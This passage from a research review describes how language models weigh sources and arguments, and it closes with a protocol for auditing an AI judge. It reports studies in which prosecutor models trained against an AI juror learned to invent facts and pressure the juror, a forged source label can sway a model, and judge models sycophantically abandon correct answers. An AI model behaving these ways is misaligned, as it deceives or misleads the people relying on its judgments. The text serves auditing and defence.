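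Better evidence comes from 1,100 human-labeled claims, which need no such matching. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Showing the judges the source improved accuracy much more than using a more expensive judge did, even though their prices differed by up to a factor of 17.

Acting on a poorly informed judge's advice can also create bad outputs. When models revised their answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised the share to 87%.

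### Repairs and costs

Tracing can suggest a better repair than deletion. In many of the pairs that Goodfire ranked highest, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Swapping those labels cut harmful answers by 78%, compared with 63% for deletion, but slightly reduced mathematical ability. The training pairs came from 20 language models, and dropping the data from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84% without that loss.

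Attribution can also reduce the amount of training data needed. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

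The cost of scoring varies widely between methods:

| Method | Data scored | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 1,000 examples | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 1,000 examples | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,000 examples | 1,170 seconds |
| Goodfire's probe | 378,000 pairs | About $30 |
| Gradient-based ranking | 378,000 pairs | About $320 |
| Language-model judge | 378,000 pairs | About $500 |

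The time for Concept Influence excludes calculating the inverse Hessian, and the $30 figure excludes building the probe. Checking a ranking also requires retraining, which Paulo and colleagues did 12 times for each set of examples they removed.

In a live system, protecting an agent from attacks can also make it less useful. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to influential text. The monitor cut the success rate of attacks from 16% to 0%, but the agent's score for completing its tasks fell from 60% to 28%.

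## Separating what a source says from who says it

Suppose the engineer deletes the inspector's report and the model becomes less confident that the girder is cracked. The deletion removed a claim about the crack, the name of the city inspector, and a page of professional-looking measurements. Any of these could have caused the change, so the engineer can't tell from this test how much effect the same claim would have had if it came from an anonymous blog.

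A crossed design separates these influences by varying one while holding the others fixed. The engineer writes two reports of similar length and style, puts each under two names, and asks the model how likely a crack is. If the model says 50% without any report, the results might be:

| Report | Signed by the inspector | Posted on an anonymous blog |
|---|---|---|
| "The girder is cracked" | 90% | 60% |
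| "The girder is sound" | 10% | 40% |

Changing whether the report describes a crack moves the model's answer by 80 points under the inspector's name and by 20 under the blog's. Replacing the blog's name with the inspector's adds 30 points when the report describes a crack and subtracts 30 when it doesn't. These effects average to zero even though the name matters a great deal, so an auditor has to measure how far the model moves towards the source's claim, whichever direction that is.

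### The Source Preference Index

For numerical estimates, Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, use the Source Preference Index, which they adapted from research on how people take advice:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the value given by the focal source (the one under study), and c is the mean of the other sources' values. Suppose a consultant says the bridge has 80 years of service left, the other sources average 50, and the model estimates 65. The index is (65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5, meaning the model's estimate is halfway between the other sources' mean and the consultant's value. The index would also be 0.5 if the consultant said 20 and the model estimated 35, so the auditor can average results for high and low claims.

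Measuring the consultant's contribution requires comparing the index across two prompts that differ only in how the consultant's claim appears, because the model might have said 65 without the consultant. The prompts should also have the same number of sources on each side, since changing another source's value can change the index even when the estimate stays the same. If the other three values were 45, 50 and 55, and the 45 changed to 80, c would rise from 50 to 61.7, and the same estimate of 65 would score only 0.18.

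### Plausible methods and impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley's prompts are workplace chats in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party disagree about a number. The topics are customer retention, advertising returns and the prevalence of a disease. The study focuses on the analyst, whose message has six versions, including a bare claim, a plausible description of methods with valid statistics, the same description with impossible statistics, and jargon from an unsuitable method.

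The researchers crossed these versions with different patterns of agreement, disclosed conflicts of interest, and signs of the senior colleague's rank. This gave 2,304 combinations per topic, and they ran each one 20 times on six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, replacing the bare claim with plausible methods and valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average. Disclosing conflicts of interest raised it by only 0.018 across all conditions, and signs of seniority had almost no effect.

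Much of the 0.445 could be reasonable, since a large sample and a suitable method are good reasons to trust an estimate. Unsuitable jargon hardly helped the analyst, so the models weren't responding to technical language alone. Their response to impossible statistics is better evidence of a fault. In one message, the analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03%. An interval that narrow would require about eight million accounts. Yet adding impossible statistics to the description of methods increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

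When they reviewed the claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time, although they also criticised every valid claim under the same instructions. In the chats about retention, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the statistic in only 12–29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

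A checklist of the relevant statistical tests didn't reliably fix this. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts make models sceptical of everything, but their figures are more mixed. With GPT-5.4, the checklist was fairly selective, lowering the index by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. With Qwen3 32B, it raised the index for both.

The tiny effect of disclosures is also hard to interpret, because some sounded like recommendations of the analyst. One added that the analyst's model had "predicted the spring surge two weeks before state surveillance caught it". A plain statement that the analyst would profit from a high estimate might have had a larger effect.

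These results differ from an influential earlier finding. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) paired web passages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and counted how often a model's answer agreed with each passage. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 relied heavily on a passage's relevance to the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone neutral did little to make a passage more convincing to the models, and sometimes made it less so.

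That finding no longer holds as a general rule about presentation, because a description of methods can now make a source dominant. But the two studies changed different things, and the weak effect of unsuitable jargon fits the older result. Neither study shows whether relevance still matters as much to current models.

### The same claim under different names

Pradhan and Goley always attributed the focal claim to an analyst. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) kept the claims fixed and changed the named sources. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. The models chose between the two values, first without named sources and then with them. The change in the probability of choosing the first table's value measures the effect of naming the sources. For example, if that probability rises from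 50% to 65% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the effect is 15 points. The researchers also reversed the order of the tables to cancel position effects.

Government sources had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers also had more influence.

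Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources in three ways:

| Social media evidence | Average shift compared with one user and one table |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Most of the effect came from repeating the text; adding a second user without a second table did little. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. In a comparison between government sources and unattributed tables, it cut the repetition effect in a small model from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the preference for government sources fell from 29.6 to 21.5. The models tested were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning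 first, so the effects may differ in size in frontier models.

### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

A model may correctly identify the more reliable source and still not follow it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this in October 2026 with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two observers disagree about a fact, such as which cabinet holds a binder. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. They swapped these records between the observers and measured how often the model chose the answer of the observer with the better record. In a separate prompt, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

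Further tests changed how many reports supported a claim and where they came from. The last four columns give changes in the models' choices, in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Repeating a report | Adding a speaker with the same evidence | Giving that speaker separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
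| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

All five models almost always identified the better record, but its effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Models that responded to one sign of reliability didn't always respond to another. For example, GPT-5.4 distinguished sharply between shared and separate evidence but almost ignored the observers' records.

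The prompt can also change these effects. With Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts before the question raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26 points. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64 points. An audit result therefore applies only to the prompt that the auditor tested.

### How much weight a source deserves

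Zhang and colleagues caution that a large effect isn't necessarily a correct one, and they set no right answer for the disputed cases. An auditor who wants to call a result a bias needs a standard. Bayes' rule provides one if the auditor can say how often each source is right. For a yes-or-no question, a report from a source that is right with probability r, whichever answer is true, multiplies the odds of its claim by

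r / (1 − r)

Suppose the inspector is right 90% of the time and the blog 60%, and the odds of a crack start out even. The inspector's report of a crack should then raise the probability to 90%, and the blog's to 60%. These are the figures in the engineer's table, so the full 30-point effect of the name is justified. If the inspector were right only 70% of the time, the same answers would show that the model gave too much weight to the inspector's name.

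The rule also helps interpret Zhang and colleagues' test. With two possible answers, an observer who is right in four of eight cases does no better than a coin toss. If nothing else favours either answer, a Bayesian would always choose the answer from the observer with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did, but would be no more than about 87.5% confident in it.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses a weaker standard, which requires only that stronger evidence make a model more confident. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, as the standard requires, but they weren't always more accurate. A model that ranks sources correctly may therefore still give them the wrong weight.

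No single ranking of sources suits every question. Models generally favour newspapers over individuals, but Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A source label also deserves less weight if anyone can write it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes a model's answer even when nothing in the text authenticates it, so an attacker could gain influence by putting an inspector's name on a false report.

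Before running the tests, the auditor should write down how much weight each feature deserves in this case. For the bridge, the auditor might weight the inspector by past accuracy and give no extra weight to rank, impossible precision or copied text.

### Two reports from one origin

Credit-sharing rules divide influence among duplicate documents, while a Bayesian standard sets how much influence the duplicates should have in total. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls sources independent when each report depends only on the fact it describes, not on other sources' reports. If two independent inspectors who are each right 90% of the time agree, even odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If the second report instead comes from a newspaper that copied the first inspector, the probability should stay at 90%.

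Many reports fall between these extremes. Two journalists might interview the same inspector and each make their own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, describe this with a number δ, the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether the other is. For two agreeing reports that are each right with probability r, the odds are multiplied by

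[r² + δr(1 − r)] / [(1 − r)² + δr(1 − r)]

The top is the probability that both are right, and the bottom is the probability that both are wrong. With their value of r = 0.65 and even starting odds, the results are:

| δ | Probability after two agreeing reports | Two reports are worth | Three reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 77.5% | 2 independent reports | 3 |
| 0.3 | 72.0% | 1.53 | 1.70 |
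| 0.6 | 68.3% | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| 1 (copies) | 65.0% | 1 | 1 |

When the prompt included all these figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three agreeing reports as worth 2.9 independent ones even when the reports were perfect copies of one another.

Telling a model to count each source once, a common remedy, can make its judgments less accurate. When reports shared a source label but had independent errors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence, which led to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku 5.5 less accurate on independent reports and more accurate on copies.

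Outside such experiments, a model rarely learns how its sources are related. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles. They also asked models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, and varied the outlet, the wording and a note about the reports' origin:

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
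|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model accepted the claim. Adding outlets made Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more likely to accept it, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to the note. Once told that the three reports were copies, it should have accepted the claims 64% of the time, as it did with one report, but it accepted none of them.

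An auditor can test this directly by keeping the speaker and the claim fixed and changing only whether the speaker relays an old observation or makes a new one. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) uses this design. Under its Bayesian standard, beliefs should not change when a report only relays old evidence.

Shared mistakes can help show whether one source copied another. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives a Bayesian test based on this idea, since independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error. If the inspector's report and the newspaper article both correctly describe a crack, neither need have copied the other, but if both give the same wrong number for the girder, one probably did.

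## Auditing which advocates and arguments persuade an AI judge

An AI judge should respond to strong arguments but not to an advocate's skill alone. Suppose the judge hears the dispute about the bridge. The city wants the bridge closed, the haulage company wants it open, and each hires an advocate. If the city's advocate points out a closure rule that the judge had overlooked, the judge should take it into account. But if the city would have lost with a clumsier advocate who made the same point, the verdict depends on how skilled an advocate the city could afford.

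Persuadability is how much a judge's decisions depend on who argues and how well, when the facts of the case stay the same. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured it for legal disputes by having different advocates argue the same cases.

### Swapping the advocates

The test cases were 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Five came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side.

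In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named the winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge configurations, most of them pairs that ran the same model with more and less reasoning. All 20 received the same prompts, for about 24,000 trials in total.

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge that ignored advocacy would let each one win about half of its trials. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's score for that pair is

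pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate in a pair wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Population persuadability is the sum of the differences for all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

This scale understates how much the choice of advocate matters to a litigant. Suppose the city wins 85% of the time with the better advocate and 55% with the worse one. The better advocate then wins 85% of its trials for the city and 45% for the company, an average of 65%, so the score is 0.15. But swapping the advocates changes the city's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, twice the score.

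Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of trials. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. At the top of that range, swapping these two advocates would change a party's chance of winning by about 80 percentage points.

The scores depend on which advocates take part. Claude and Gemini were about equally persuasive, so most judges had low scores for that pair, but individual arguments could still have decided many of those cases. Random variation also raises the scores, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04. All 20 judges favoured some advocates significantly more than chance would explain, but the lowest scores probably overstate how persuadable those judges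 are.

### What a low score can mean

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case and keeps to it. It can also get one because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to separate these explanations. Five of the six judges below have almost the same persuadability, but they behave very differently:

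| Judge | Population persuadability | Outcome changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument | The same, with the judge's first answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more thinking | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
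| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.20 | 26% | 93% | 69% |

To test the effect of order, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed between 11% and 58% of outcomes, depending on which of the 20 judges decided the trials. Eight judges also had a significant overall preference for the first or the second party.

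GPT-5-nano had no such preference at its minimal reasoning setting, where it chose the first party 51% of the time. Deciding by coin flip would give about the same split, but about half of the outcomes would change when the parties' order was reversed. An auditor who checked only how often the first party won would have missed this problem.

At the other end of the range, some of the changes may be unrelated to order. When Gemini decided cases without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, which is more than the 11% that changed on reversal. Rerunning the same prompts in their original order and comparing that rate of change with the rate on reversal would be a better control.

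In the one-sided test, each judge first decided the case without arguments, then was given GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. The large closed models changed their answers in 7–19% of trials. GPT-5-nano at its minimal setting and the two small Mistral models changed theirs in 75–86% of trials, although they had seemed hard to persuade when given both sides. This suggests that they accept whichever argument they are given and can't choose well between two.

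The test doesn't show that the large models have the balance right. The questions had divided appeal judges, so a model that keeps its first answer 93% of the time after reading a strong argument against it may be too hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis don't propose a correct level of persuadability, and they regard how much is too much as a political question.

### Hearing one side or both

The last column of the table shows results when the judge's first answer stayed in the conversation and the user replied with the opposing argument. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often than when it saw the argument alone, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer five times as often. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but a judge that hears two opposing parties has no single user to agree with.

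Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied the same effect using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They took questions on which two models disagreed and showed the first model the second one's full reasoning. On average, eight models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when they had to judge the two answers side by side.

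Because some changes of mind are improvements, Kim and Khashabi also calculate

correction rate = share of wrong answers given up − share of right answers given up

where giving up an answer means adopting the challenger's. In the side-by-side format, the models gave up 55.7% of their wrong answers and 31.1% of their right ones, for a correction rate of 24.6 points. For full rebuttals it was 21.1. A bare assertion such as "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time, but its correction rate was only 17.1. The models therefore changed their answers most often in response to the message that gave them no reasons, and were less selective about which answers they gave up.

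Tone may not explain all of this, because the formal rebuttals, unlike the casual ones, included an instruction to the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

An auditor can also test for deference on questions with no right answer by having different users argue opposite sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 assistants and 38 mostly contested topics, using simulated users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. A model that ends up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent is deferring to the user. The median model did this on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their side over five turns without asking for its opinion.

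Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, following the user's arguments on only 8% of topics. But in the legal cases, when its first answer was in view, it abandoned that answer in 75–88% of trials. An assistant's resistance to pressure can differ between settings, so the audit should use the format in which the judge will work.

### Legal content or rhetorical form

Persuadability is more acceptable if better advocates win because they find better legal points. To test whether this is why they win, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If strong advocates had been winning by finding points that weak ones missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them. Population persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the decreases was statistically significant.

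Suttle and Lillis also had each advocate argue against a copy of itself and showed only one copy the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. Most margins were small, with win rates from 51% to 68%, and only one was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate a probability of 0.004 that all eight would come out this way by chance. That figure is valid only if the combinations are independent. They aren't if the judges read the same pairs of arguments, as they did in the main experiment.

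A third test compared American and Irish cases. Models were probably trained on more American law than Irish law, so if legal content matters, the quality of the arguments should make more difference in the American cases. Persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each country, and they may have differed in other ways. Together, the tests suggest that content plays some part, but they don't show how large it is.

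Human opinion gave little help in deciding which arguments deserved to win. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of the same case, and agreed on only 100, barely better than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may be responding to features that lawyers don't value, or the graduates may have been too inconsistent to reveal the difference between GPT-4o and the other models.

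Suttle and Lillis then looked for those features by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 count and classify the points in every submission. For 15 of the 20 judges, the advocate that made more points won more often. The link between the number of points and winning was significant for eight judges, of which five favoured the advocate with more points and three favoured the one with fewer. Claude made the most points of any advocate, so a judge that ruled against its submissions for another reason would also appear to prefer fewer points. The counts are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on the number of points in only one of 50 submissions. Mixing types of argument made little difference.

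Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. As Suttle and Lillis point out, advocates may argue from purpose when the wording is against them, and then the weak position explains both the choice of argument and the loss. The result is therefore not a reason for advocates to avoid arguing from purpose.

### Testing one feature at a time

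The way around this problem is for the auditor, not the advocate, to decide which arguments have a feature. Take the haulage company's letter. The auditor writes four versions, with or without a set of load measurements, and in polished or clumsy prose. If the judge keeps the bridge open at these rates, both features matter:

| Letter | Clumsy | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Without measurements | 20% | 30% |
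| With measurements | 50% | 70% |

The measurements add 35 points on average and the polish adds 15. A clumsier letter with the same facts would have done 20 points worse. The table also shows that polish helps more when the letter contains measurements, which a test of polish alone would miss.

One letter can't show how polish affects arguments in general. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) avoided this problem by writing many examples of each rhetorical element. Their 336 arguments covered 14 elements, including appeals to authority, personal attacks and metaphors, on both sides of 12 British policy issues. Participants read pairs of arguments that took opposite sides of an issue and used different elements, then chose the more persuasive one or called it a tie.

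Appeals to authority did well on average, and personal attacks and metaphors did badly, but these differences were modest. Persuasiveness varied much more among arguments that used the same rhetorical element, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments. An experiment with a single example of each element could easily have ranked the elements in the wrong order. In a second experiment, Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the persuasiveness ratings strongly predicted how much the arguments changed other people's attitudes.

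The average effect of a feature is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive any particular argument will be. Hewitt (2024) found a similar pattern in 617 political campaign advertisements tested on more than 500,000 people, where common theories of persuasion had only limited power to predict which ones would work.

Random assignment of arguments to readers doesn't remove every confounder. An appeal to authority may also be longer or contain more numbers than a metaphor, and readers may be responding to that. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed the 13,268 comparisons with an adjustment for such differences. They had a language model reproduce each argument and recorded the model's internal representation R of it. They then fitted

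log[ P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k) ] = δ(k) + β(j) − β(j′) + h(R(j)) − h(R(j′))

Y is 0 if the reader prefers argument j, 1 for a tie, and 2 if the reader prefers j′. The constant δ(k) sets how common each response is. β is the persuasiveness of an argument's rhetorical element. A neural network learns h, which represents everything else in the text that affects the reader's preference. If one element's β is 0.4 higher than another's and all else is equal, the odds of preferring its argument are about 1.5 times as high.

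The ranking stayed much the same, with appeals to authority at the top and personal attacks reducing persuasiveness, but the estimates were more precise. The original analysis had not found a significant effect for appeals to authority. The adjustment still has to separate an element from what usually accompanies it. If citing an expert normally means adding a number, removing the effect of numbers also removes part of what makes such appeals work.

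A stricter approach keeps the wording almost constant. Damann, Knox and Lucas did this for spoken campaign rhetoric by comparing near-identical catchphrases and by having voice actors record versions that differed in specific vocal features. For written arguments to an AI judge, the nearest equivalent is to edit one feature and have someone who doesn't know why it was edited check whether anything else changed.

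### When the persuader learns from the judge

The advocates in the legal audit wrote their arguments without any feedback from the judges. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead trained advocates on a judge's reactions. They trained two small models as prosecutors, using records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade an AI juror, working from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

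When the juror started at 10%, one prosecutor raised its belief by an average of 49 points before training and 86 points after. The other prosecutor's average went from 37 to 86 points. The prosecutors invented about one fact per case before training and more than six after. They also pressured the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 exchanges for 42 persuasion strategies to find out which were associated with success. They subtracted the average result for each case and each experimental set-up, then correlated the remainder with the use of each strategy. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing facts had some of the strongest positive correlations, but so did legitimate strategies such as logical appeals.

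These correlations don't show what effect each strategy would have if an auditor added it to an argument, because the prosecutor may have chosen different strategies for different situations. In some runs, the prosecutor's prompt limited it to one strategy. Comparing these runs by assigned strategy, whether or not the prosecutor followed it, would give a cleaner estimate. The same model labelled the strategies and played the juror, so the labeller and the juror could share blind spots.

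Penalising the prosecutors for each illegitimate strategy more than halved their use of such strategies, but also limited the improvement in persuasion to about 27%. Teaching them to recognise invented facts made them almost perfect at spotting the inventions, but they continued to use illegitimate strategies about as often. An audit based on ordinary advocates can therefore make a judge look safer than it would be against an advocate trained to exploit it.

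*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised study of AI persuasion, which used human audiences. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts, each with a different persuasion strategy. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values.

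The strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. But the experiments randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and the prompt for facts may also have changed the tone or length of a conversation. The study therefore identifies an effective method and a likely reason it works, but not which claim changed a person's mind.

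When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the prompt for facts, compared with 78% under the other prompts. But inaccuracy didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to use fabricated information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An auditor still has reason to test true and invented facts separately, because the AI juror's results seemed to suggest the opposite of what was found in people.

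### An audit protocol

For the bridge judge, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Before any runs, write down what should change a verdict, such as a new measurement, and what shouldn't, such as order or polish.
2. Choose many cases like those the judge will decide. Include some with known answers, so that the audit can measure whether persuasion makes the judge more accurate.
3. Collect arguments from advocates of different ability, including one trained or repeatedly revised to persuade this particular judge.
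4. Have each advocate argue each side, in both orders. This separates the effects of the advocate, the order and the merits of the case.
5. Rerun some prompts unchanged to measure random variation. Then run the cases with no arguments, with only the first side's and with only the second side's.
6. Edit one feature at a time in many different arguments, and add invented facts to some of them.
7. Use the results to predict which arguments will win in new cases, and check the predictions.

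The usual sample-size formula gives the number of runs needed per comparison, but extra runs don't make up for a shortage of cases. Suttle and Lillis's 24,000 trials covered only 15 disputes. Margins of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole cases rather than individual runs.

Several results are signs that the audit has gone wrong or that its main score is misleading:

| Sign | Likely explanation |
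|---|---|
| Persuadability stays about the same when the auditor randomly swaps the advocates' names in the recorded verdicts. | The score is mostly noise. |
| Persuadability is low, but reversing the order changes nearly half of the outcomes. | The judge can't compare the arguments. |
| A feature's effect disappears when the auditor drops one case or one advocate. | The feature was standing in for something else. |
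| The judge changes right answers as readily as wrong ones. | It is responding to pressure, not to reasons. |
| Invented facts work as well as true ones that the judge could check. | It isn't checking claims against the evidence. |

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the legal audit, so Suttle and Lillis had to run the later tests on its successor. An organisation that uses an AI judge should expect to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.
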